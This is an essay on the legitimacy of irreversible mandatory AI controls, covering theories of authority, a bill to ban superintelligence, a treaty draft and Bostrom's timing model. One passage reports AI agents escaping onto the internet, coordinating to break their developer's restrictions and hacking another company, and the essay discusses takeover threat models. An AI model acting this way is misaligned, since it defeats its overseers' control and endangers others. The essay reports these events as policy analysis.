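# The Legitimacy of Hard-to-Reverse Mandatory Controls on AI

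## What makes a compulsory measure legitimate, and what makes it hard to reverse

A mandatory control on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule on training or deploying AI systems that is backed by penalties or force and that the people it covers cannot opt out of. Some of these rules would be easy to repeal, but a legislature could also ban a technology with no end date and no procedure for lifting the ban. A company can do something just as final by releasing an AI system that nobody can recall. In both cases a few people decide for many others, including some not yet born, which raises the question of who has the right to do so.

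*Legitimacy* (Bagg and Knight, 2014) describes political legitimacy, in its most general form, as a question about "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do". That wording fits a legislature better than a company, because a company that releases an AI system changes the world everyone has to live in without giving anyone orders. The release may be right or wrong, but strictly speaking it is not an exercise of authority. Whether anyone has the right to stop the release is still a question of authority, and if nobody has that right, the company decides for everyone by default.

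### Legitimacy, justification, law and approval

Legitimacy is the right of an authority to impose binding rules and enforce them. According to Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, a legitimate state has the right to be the only body that imposes duties on its subjects, to expect them to comply, and to use coercion when they don't. He distinguishes legitimacy from justification, which means showing that a measure is right, regardless of who imposes it. On his account, justifying something is mostly a matter of answering objections to it. Some objections are comparative (another measure would be better) and some are not (the measure is wrong in itself). One comparative objection to a permanent AI ban is that a two-year pause would be enough, and a noncomparative one is that it is wrong for the state to forbid research at all. Good answers to both would show that the ban is a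 good measure, but not that any particular body has the right to impose it.

Suppose a village draws its water from a single well, and a chemist who lives there finds arsenic in it. She fills the well with concrete and announces that she will fine anyone who digs another. If her test is sound, closing the well may have been right, and to that extent she has a justification, but she still has no right to fine anybody. If a forgotten ordinance gives the owner of her house control over the village's water, her rule is lawful, though a villager could fairly ask what right the lawmaker had to pass it. If the neighbours are grateful and pay the fines willingly, she has popular acceptance too, but she would have had just as much if she had faked the test. An elected council that misread the same test and voted to keep the well open might have had every right to decide and still have decided badly.

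The point about the faked test is close to Simmons's objection to the sociologist Max Weber, who considers a regime legitimate when the people under it believe it is. On that view, Simmons argues, a state could create its own legitimacy by indoctrination. Weber's definition is much more useful for explaining why people obey than for deciding whether they ought to. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), takes a middle position. He holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their believing it is legitimate.

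Simmons compares the state with a business to explain why good reasons don't amount to a right to rule. A firm can be efficient, generous and good for its willing customers, but this doesn't give it a right to make anyone else a customer, even if it would collapse unless the unwilling joined. This argument is awkward for anyone who wants a ban on AI, since a ban may well be worthless unless everyone takes part.

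Many philosophers think that Simmons draws the line too sharply. Immanuel Kant held that nobody's rights are secure outside a civil state, and that a person who stays outside one makes his neighbours less secure merely by living next to them. Everybody therefore has a duty to join, and the state's right to rule comes from the need for it. Christopher Wellman similarly argues that a state is entitled to restrict your liberty partly because doing so benefits other people, whom you have a duty to help. Simmons replies to Kant that a lone outsider who respects other people's rights poses only a minor threat, which a secure society can easily counter. That seems right about hermits, but whether it is right about a laboratory outside an AI ban depends on how much harm one laboratory could do.

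### Four accounts of the right to rule

The oldest modern account of legitimacy rests on consent. Locke argues in *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690) that people are by nature free to order their actions and possessions as they see fit, within the law of nature and "without asking leave, or depending upon the will of any other man". He concludes that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". The consent must be free, and it covers only what the person agreed to, so a government that oversteps those terms loses its right to rule.

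Irreversible measures are a problem for this account. Someone can withdraw consent from a government, but that cannot undo an operation a government surgeon has performed or the copying of a file by strangers, and people born afterwards never had the chance to consent. Simmons's version is stricter, because he thinks a state is legitimate or illegitimate towards each person separately. A permanent ban would then bind only those who had agreed to the state's rule and would merely coerce everyone else. Locke tried to avoid such results by counting residence in a country as tacit consent. Simmons rejects this, and David Hume had already objected that nearly all states began in violence, without anyone's agreement.

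A Lockean state may stop a company from doing something dangerous. Everyone has a natural duty not to harm others, and Simmons allows the state to demand of the unwilling whatever one person may demand of another without a state. A developer who never consented to the state's authority can therefore still have a duty not to release a system that will injure strangers. On this view, however, the state may not stop him from doing harmless research to make the rest of the population feel better. The legitimacy of a control thus depends in large part on whether the danger is real, and consent theory offers no special way to determine that.

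Another view is that a measure is legitimate if it was made by a fair democratic procedure. In its purest form, this view holds that only the procedure counts, because there is no agreed standard for judging outcomes and a fair way of settling disagreements is therefore the only available source of legitimacy. This implies that an irreversible law is just as legitimate as an easily repealed one, provided that the debate and the vote were properly conducted. David Estlund objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that tossing a coin is also fair. Proceduralists reply that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. But if legitimacy rests on equality, it matters who counts among the equals. A majority that puts a matter beyond the reach of later majorities gives itself a say that it denies to them. A parliament that fails to vote, and so allows the release of an AI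 system that cannot be recalled, leaves later majorities no better off.

Other democrats value voting because it tends to find the right answer. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a properly conducted vote reveals the common good, and that the losers should conclude that they had been mistaken about it. The mathematics that people usually bring in support is the Condorcet jury theorem. Let there be two options, one of them correct, and let an odd number *n* of voters each choose correctly with probability *p*, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct is then

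*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, three voters get it right about 65 per cent of the time and 101 voters about 98 per cent of the time. The theorem is just as strong in the other direction. If *p* is 0.4, three voters are right about 35 per cent of the time and 101 voters about 2 per cent.

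The argument therefore depends on voters being better than chance and judging independently. If they have all taken their view from the same mistaken expert, a hundred votes carry about as much information as one. This is tolerable with an ordinary law, because better-informed voters can correct the mistake at a later election, but if the law is irreversible, that election comes too late to help those already affected. It is also unattractive to tell the minority to fall silent once the majority has supposedly found the right answer. Cristina Lafont argues that democracy owes each citizen a justification as an equal, and that nobody has to defer blindly to others just because those others are more likely to be correct.

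Fabienne Peter (2023), in a book on the grounds of legitimacy, argues that the legitimacy of a decision depends on more than respect for the citizens' will. Her example is an elected government that does not protect its population from climate change. She and Ross Mittiga, in separate works, have asked whether non-democratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. Some people believe that advanced AI fits this description. Their critics would mostly dispute that the evidence is robust, and Peter herself holds that the evidence in politics often does not support only one answer, which is a reason not to simply hand power to whoever claims to know the answer.

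John Rawls sets a standard between actual consent and a majority vote. His liberal principle of legitimacy, as restated in 2001, is that political power is legitimate only when it is exercised in accordance with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. He also says that officials who decide fundamental questions should rely on reasons that people of different faiths and philosophies can share. By this standard, a legislator could argue for forbidding AI on the grounds that it may kill people, but not on the grounds that making minds is blasphemy.

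Rawls applied the requirement of public justification chiefly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and an ordinary safety regulation is probably neither. But a prohibition meant to hold for all time is arguably closer to a constitutional provision, in which case its defenders owe the fuller justification. That may be hard to give, because reasonable people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. If legitimate coercion needs a consensus on the substantive reasons for it, then we must either call many of these people unreasonable or accept that the state is allowed to do rather little. Gerald Gaus and others relax the demand by requiring only that reasonable people can converge on a decision, each for their own reasons. A trade unionist and a bishop could then support the same ban on different grounds. The burden of proof would still fall on the legislature, as the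 party that coerces, rather than on the company. A Rawlsian could object that this is lopsided, because the laws of property and liability under which the company operates are coercive too.

Rawls also holds that legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so a legitimate authority may make an unjust law. Being able to campaign for repeal ordinarily gives people a decent reason to put up with such a law. They no longer have that reason when repeal would not restore anything.

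Finally, Joseph Raz treats authority as a service to the people subject to it. His normal justification thesis, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that a person usually has authority over someone who would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by trying to work matters out alone. A patient who wants a safe medicine, for example, does better to follow a competent drug regulator than to test the pills herself. When this condition holds, the directive replaces her own weighing of most of the relevant reasons instead of being one more reason to weigh. Raz later added that the matter must be one where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Whom to marry is not such a matter, even if an official would choose better, and whether to have children presumably isn't either.

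The thesis is about what is likely, so it supports a regulator that issues thousands of directives better than one that issues a single irrevocable directive. The patient who follows the regulator for forty years will sometimes be led into a mistake, but she will still be better off overall. When a measure is imposed once on a whole population, there are no later decisions to offset a mistake. An authority may also know better than its subjects when it acts, but a rule it cannot take back will go on binding people who by then know better than it did. On the other hand, the service test does not support a company that releases a system on its own judgement, unless the company can show that everyone else does well to trust that judgement.

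Raz concedes in *The Problem of Authority*, a later defence of his service conception, that many readers found the conception implausible and perhaps too thin. Hershovitz (2003) argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. He observes that a democracy has no sharp division between those who bind and those who are bound. If he is right, an agency of brilliant experts could pass Raz's test and still lack something that an elected assembly has.

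### The harm principle

All four accounts concern who may rule and on what basis. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill proposed a limit on what anyone, including an elected majority, may do with that power. Under his harm principle, a person may be coerced only to prevent harm to others. Neither the person's own good nor other people's disgust is a sufficient reason.

The principle gives a necessary condition for compulsion, not a sufficient one. If an act harms others, society may consider prohibiting it, but whether it should depends on whether the prohibition would do more good than harm. The principle also doesn't settle how probable or how near the harm must be. Most of the dispute about AI is over this question, because a system that has injured nobody so far might still be about to injure everybody. Mill also excluded children from the principle, and he wrote that despotism was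 a legitimate way of governing "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Since even the best-known defender of individual liberty excluded whole peoples from his principle, it matters a great deal who decides the exceptions.

### Four ways of being hard to undo

A measure is hard to reverse if its effects can't be undone, or can be undone only with great effort or expense or after a long delay. The difficulty may come from changes to people's bodies or the physical world, from the law, or from the institutions that grow up around a rule.

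Surgery is the clearest bodily example of a measure that is hard to reverse. Cutting a woman's fallopian tubes ends her ability to conceive. A surgeon can sometimes rejoin them, though the repair does not always work. Even a successful repair does not restore the years in between, and if those were her last fertile years, she still cannot have a child.

Physical irreversibility comes from destroying or copying things. A developer may publish an AI model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run it. Even if the developer then deletes its own copy, everyone who downloaded the weights still has them. How hard this is to reverse depends on how many copies exist and who has them. Ten known customers might return or erase theirs, but ten thousand strangers will not. Destruction can also be more or less reversible, since burning a manuscript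 loses the text for good only if no other copy exists.

A rule can be hard to undo because of the legal steps that repeal requires. An ordinary statute is easy to undo because the next majority can repeal it. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, and removing an amendment takes another amendment. The prohibition of alcohol, added to the Constitution in 1919 with no end date, was difficult to remove, but the country repealed it in 1933. Germany's constitution goes further by forbidding any amendment that touches certain principles, including human dignity.

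A rule that is easy to repeal on paper may be hard to repeal in practice once people depend on it. In 1954 the United States Congress began to subsidise wool and mohair, partly to secure wool for military uniforms. The military need soon faded, and a simple majority could have ended the payments in any year, but the ranchers who received them cared much more than taxpayers did. Congress did not vote to end the payments until 1993, and it restored support for mohair in 2002. An agency whose staff and budget depend on enforcing a prohibition has a similar interest in keeping it, and so do firms that have profited from the absence of a competitor.

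These difficulties often occur together, and removing one may leave another in place. A legislature can quickly repeal a sterilisation law, but repeal doesn't undo the operations performed under it. A permanent ban on some form of AI would be legally hard to reverse from the start if lawmakers had entrenched it (made it harder to repeal than it was to adopt), and it could become institutionally harder to reverse as agencies formed and researchers moved to other work. The release of a model becomes physically hard to reverse within hours. Whether a mistaken ban or a mistaken release would be worse depends partly on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

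Compulsory sterilisation is the best documented case of an irreversible measure that legislatures, courts and scientific experts approved and their successors disowned. Lawful procedure, expert agreement and the aim of preventing harm did not protect the people the state sterilised, which is a reason to doubt that any of these is enough to make such a measure legitimate.

Some people hold that a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, would be legitimate, and a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposes one. Their opponents hold that no authority could rightfully impose such a ban. A third group would allow compulsion only under strict conditions, such as that the law include a test that ends the prohibition once it is met.

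## The case for permanently banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had already called for a prohibition in October 2025, and researchers at another nonprofit have drafted an international treaty, but both proposals would allow the ban to end under certain conditions. Supporters of all three generally believe that building superintelligence would endanger everyone, and that no company has the right to take that risk on everyone's behalf.

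### What the bill would forbid

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion could cover a system that was mediocre at most things but extremely good at designing viruses.

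The sponsors first proposed a broader definition. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The change matters because a prosecutor could argue that some existing products already match people across a broad range of tasks. The release also omits the clause about easily modified systems. Without such a clause, a company could keep a system just below the threshold and sell the upgrade separately.

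The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human help (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). If regulators took the wording on deception literally, they could ban many ordinary chatbots.

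Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Unlike the ban, the pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could easily manipulate this condition, either ending the pause by filling the posts quickly and approving lax rules, or prolonging it by leaving some posts empty.

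After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get approval before releasing anything to the public. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If somebody built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. This power would be hard to rely on, because a system that meets the second definition can, by assumption, plan and carry out the overthrow of the people trying to delete it. The power would be more useful against a system that barely qualified as a superintelligence, or one that nobody had yet switched on.

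Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting on their own, who violated the law recklessly. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless. This standard suits AI fairly well, because developers often can't tell what a system will be able to do until they have trained it. But it also requires a threshold that companies can identify in advance. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before training starts.

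The ban would be permanent in the sense that it has no end date, but a later Congress could repeal it like any ordinary statute. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that his government would encourage superintelligence. The bill went to committee and was still there when Tom's Guide described it. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They want Democrats to make it a top priority if the party wins both houses in the November elections.

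### Two prohibitions with a way out

The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in CBS News's *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The bill's threshold is much lower. A system that outperformed ordinary people at most tasks, but not the best mathematicians and novelists at theirs, would be illegal under the bill but outside the institute's definition.

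The prohibition could be lifted only with scientific consensus, which bears on whether building the system would be right, and public buy-in, which bears on who is entitled to decide. The chemist who closed the village well met the first sort of condition, if her test was sound, but not the second. The statement doesn't specify how to establish that either condition has been met. Suppose that 85 per cent of the relevant scientists thought a design was safe and the rest thought it would kill everybody. One government might call that a broad consensus and another might call it an alarming amount of dissent. If the standard is strict enough, a small group of scientists could keep the nominally conditional prohibition in place indefinitely.

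The draft treaty comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bill, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A lower limit of 10^23 would apply to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. People could keep using existing AI systems.

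To enforce these limits, the coalition would track the specialised chips on which companies train AI. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of data-centre chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty can exempt smaller collections because they would take years to reach 10^24 operations. An H100 does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would do 6.4 × 10^15 a second and need about five years. They could still reach 10^22 operations in under three weeks, but the treaty treats models of that size as much less dangerous.

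A limit on computation works only while dangerous systems need a lot of it. If someone discovered how to train the same system with a hundredth of the operations, it could be built in a garage. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training methods. This is probably its most intrusive provision, because limiting chips mostly affects a few large companies, while a ban on research could make a mathematician a criminal for working out an idea on paper.

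Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their measures does not yet exist. They think the measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI could make them less effective. Each year of delay makes their limits harder to enforce. MIRI's researchers are among the most pessimistic people in the field, but their treaty too is meant to last only until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, however long that takes, rather than permanently.

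### The argument from unconsented risk

Sanders gave the core of the case in the statement that accompanied the first announcement, his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. He complained that a few companies were deciding the future of humanity, and said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

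1. Building superintelligence would impose a grave and irreversible risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. No private body has the right to impose such a risk.
3. When somebody is about to impose a risk that they have no right to impose, a public body may stop them, by force if necessary.
4. So a public body may stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The first premise is partly a forecast. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Max Tegmark of MIT thinks it far more likely than not that people will lose control within a few decades if companies race without restraint. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome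 of the current path. These people know the technology well, but their estimates are judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Other experts give much lower estimates.

Recent accidents give the forecast some support. In July 2026, according to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break OpenAI's restrictions on them. One of OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while OpenAI was testing it. This is some evidence that a system can do harm before its developer releases it, which helps explain why the bill forbids building superintelligence as well as deploying it. The accidents aren't evidence that a loss of control would be permanent, since people discovered the breach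 and OpenAI is still in business. To argue that it would be permanent, supporters also claim that a system much cleverer than its developers could stop them from regaining control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even if it obeyed the company that built it, because a tiny number of people would then have more power than anyone in history. That concentration of power could be as hard to undo as a loss of control, and the rest of the population would have had as little say in it. Someone who thinks engineers will solve the control problem can therefore still accept the first premise.

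Imposing a risk on people can arguably wrong them even if it never harms them. The philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that it takes away safe options they would otherwise have had, and that a person's autonomy depends on her options as well as on what happens to her. Suppose a man keeps leaking gas cylinders in the cellar of a block of flats for a year, then moves away without anyone being hurt or finding out. On this view, the other residents spent the year without the option of sleeping in a safe building. A sceptic may reply that an option nobody missed was not worth much. But a resident who heard about the cylinders could have moved out, whereas nobody can move out of a world that contains a hostile superintelligence.

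Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher of risk, proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm to their health or property. Other considerations can override a prima facie right, but the person who wants to impose the risk has to produce them. This reverses a common way of arguing about AI, in which critics have to prove that a system is dangerous before anyone may interfere with it.

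A company could point out that its customers accepted its terms of service, but they can't accept them on behalf of a farmer in Malawi who has never used its products. It could also say that no law forbids the work, but this doesn't help much, since the village chemist had an ordinance in her favor too. Casar says that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. And a company may sincerely expect to benefit everyone, but, as Simmons argued about efficient firms, this gives it no right to make anyone take part.

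Sanders's office says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to stop or pause development if it outran their safeguards, but that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour its commitment. Whether or not this criticism is fair, even a company that kept such a promise would decide for itself when the danger was too great and when it had passed. Casar makes a similar point in Roll Call, saying that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

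The same reasoning applies to governments, even though the second premise mentions only private bodies. If the United States built a superintelligence in a national laboratory after a vote in Congress, Americans would at least have had some say, but more than nine tenths of the people at risk live elsewhere. A defender of the argument should probably conclude that no single country may impose the risk either. The bill forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but a US law cannot stop a laboratory in Shanghai. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, and Casar acknowledges that some people object to a compulsory pause at home without one.

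The third premise is needed to get from the claim that developers are acting wrongly to the claim that legislators may stop them. It holds even on Simmons's strict theory of legitimacy, which lets a state stop dangerous acts by people who never consented to its rule. Mill's harm principle also supports it, since the ban protects other people rather than the developers themselves. If your neighbour is about to light a bonfire beside a petrol store, you may take away his matches, even if he never agreed to your authority. But the permission extends only as far as the danger requires, so you may not also destroy his house or read his letters for the next forty years. Critics fear that enforcing a ban would lead to tyranny, while supporters reply that only a few companies can train systems on this scale.

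### Would the argument forbid driving?

People do not consent to most of the risks that others impose on them. A pedestrian has not agreed to let any particular driver endanger her, and nobody asked her about the gas main under her street or the aeroplanes overhead. If every risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, a bus company would need the agreement of a whole city, and a single resident could stop the service. Because this principle would forbid even ordinary buses, it is not a good reason to forbid anything else.

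Hansson recognises that a right against all risk would make social life impossible. He would therefore allow a person to be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian bears the risk of traffic, but she also benefits from ambulances and deliveries and may drive a car herself, so the arrangement is fair to her even though she never agreed to it. By Hansson's test, the bus company doesn't need her consent, but it would need a much stronger justification for running its most dangerous buses only through poor districts.

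Superintelligence does not currently seem to belong to such a system. A few companies would collect most of the profits while everyone bore the risk, and extinction would leave no one to compensate. Developers can answer that the benefits might be enormous and might reach everyone. A seventy-year-old who would otherwise die soon of an incurable disease could sensibly accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if she thought the other 90 per cent included a cure, though she might hesitate to make the same choice for her granddaughter. The developers' answer also depends on the benefits being shared, which no law currently guarantees.

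The other reply to the objection is that this risk is far larger than those of ordinary life. That is true for the population as a whole. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the expected death toll among eight billion people is 80 million, about 67 times the 1.19 million people who die on the roads each year by the World Health Organization's estimate. But around one death in fifty worldwide is a road death, so a person with a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is more likely to die in traffic. At 10 per cent, her risk from AI is about five times her risk from traffic. Many philosophers who reject adding up harms across people, and ask instead what each individual could object to, would find the case for a ban overwhelming at Hubinger's figure and rather ordinary at a tenth of it.

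At the lower figure, supporters of a ban need to rely on the permanence of extinction. Road deaths are spread over generations, and survivors can learn from them. Governments made cars safer by studying crashes and requiring seat belts, better brakes and sober drivers. If the first superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which many people consider the worst part, though philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from being born wrongs anybody.

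But the permanence of a feared harm isn't enough to justify a ban either. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That would have been as grave, irreversible and unconsented as anything in the debate about AI, yet very few people now think a government should have banned the collider. The physicists had a good answer, which was that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and other bodies with greater energy for billions of years without destroying them. Nobody can offer comparable reassurance about superintelligence, because there is no similar natural record to draw on. The argument from unconsented risk therefore needs a danger that is credible on the evidence as well as grave, and people who think the present forecasts are fantasy will not accept its first premise.

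### From stopping to banning permanently

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a public body may stop people from building superintelligence while the risk is grave and the people exposed to it have not agreed. Either fact could change, since researchers might find a way to prove a design safe, or most of the world might decide to take the risk. The Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting its prohibition describe changes of this kind, so the argument fits that prohibition better than the permanent ban in the bill.

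A defender of the permanent ban could insist on the consent of every single person, and because someone among eight billion people will always refuse, the ban would never end. But the same standard would have kept buses off the road. If she accepts a more reasonable standard, such as Hansson's fair deal or a large majority in a free vote, she has to allow that people could one day meet it. People not yet born raise the same problem, because they can consent neither to the risk nor to living without whatever a safe superintelligence might have given them.

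She has a better argument, which is that it is hard to tell when a condition for lifting the ban has been met. Most of the people best placed to certify that a superintelligence is safe would work, or hope to work, for the companies that want to build it. They might be wrong even if they agreed with one another, and no test on a weaker system can show for certain how a stronger one will behave. If the law sets out a procedure for lifting the ban, rich companies will spend heavily to get through it, whereas without one they could only lobby Congress to change the law.

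Because the bill would be an ordinary statute, however, a majority in each house and a willing president could make superintelligence legal again, subject to the Senate's usual rules, without consulting scientists. Under the Future of Life Institute's conditions, anyone seeking to lift the ban would first have to convince both scientists and the public. The ban that its sponsors call permanent could therefore turn out to be easier to lift than the Institute's.

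## The case against a permanent ban

Opponents of a permanent ban can argue that it is bad policy or that no authority has the right to impose it. They often conflate these objections, which differ in what they imply about obeying the ban. A citizen who thinks the ban is only bad policy should usually obey it and campaign for repeal, but one who thinks nobody had the right to impose it may see no reason to obey except to avoid punishment.

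### Lives lost by waiting

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, condemned the Sanders and Casar bill on the day they announced it. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the worst risks are still speculative. On this view, Congress would give up fairly certain benefits to avoid uncertain harms. But some of those benefits might come from AI well short of superintelligence, and companies could still build such AI with the new department's approval.

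Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has long warned about superintelligence, makes an argument that doesn't depend on the risk being small. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so never building superintelligence is not a safe choice for people now alive. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist (a "person-affecting" stance) and leaves future generations for later work.

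His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, which works out at a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

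(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33 per cent, which is still a lot of risk to accept for 20 years.

Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if they launched today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best delay in years is

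*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best delay is then a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Beyond that point, another year of waiting costs the average person more in ordinary danger of dying than it saves her in danger from AI. If researchers could remove only a hundredth of the risk each year, the formula would favour launching immediately, because waiting would achieve so little. If they could remove nine tenths, it would favour waiting about 20 months.

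Bostrom then adds complications, such as people caring less about distant years and valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. These often lengthen the delay, but rarely to more than a few years unless the starting risk is very high. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before releasing it widely. People who are old, ill or poor would do best with an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A permanent ban is the best choice in the basic model only if the risk is above 97 per cent and researchers can never reduce it.

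Bostrom says none of this is a policy recommendation, because nobody can simply pick a launch date. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so people think it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. It might move the work to less careful countries, or into the armed forces if the law exempts national security. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so AI leaps forward dangerously when the pause ends. A pause could also cause a recession, turn some campaigners violent, or leave people exposed to other dangers that better AI would have reduced.

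A short pause might also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares ending a pause to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can put off at every moment for the same reason. The people in charge of lifting a ban will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. By then, other fairly healthy people will have replaced them. A leading company that pauses on its own will start again when a competitor catches up, but a government is under much less pressure to lift a ban.

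In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis settles much of the question in advance by leaving out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and future people counted. Bostrom is open about this restriction, but Haggstrom still holds him responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first.

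Haggstrom also complains that the model counts years of well-being and mostly leaves out what people want. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers that a grandmother might want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but replies that the grandchildren might want to hurry for hers, so these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true within a family, but his reply omits anyone who cares about people not yet born.

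Haggstrom's most important objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a blanket ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. Superintelligence would be more like an operation on eight billion people at once, many of them young and healthy, in which either all of them recover or none does. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't give a company the right to go ahead.

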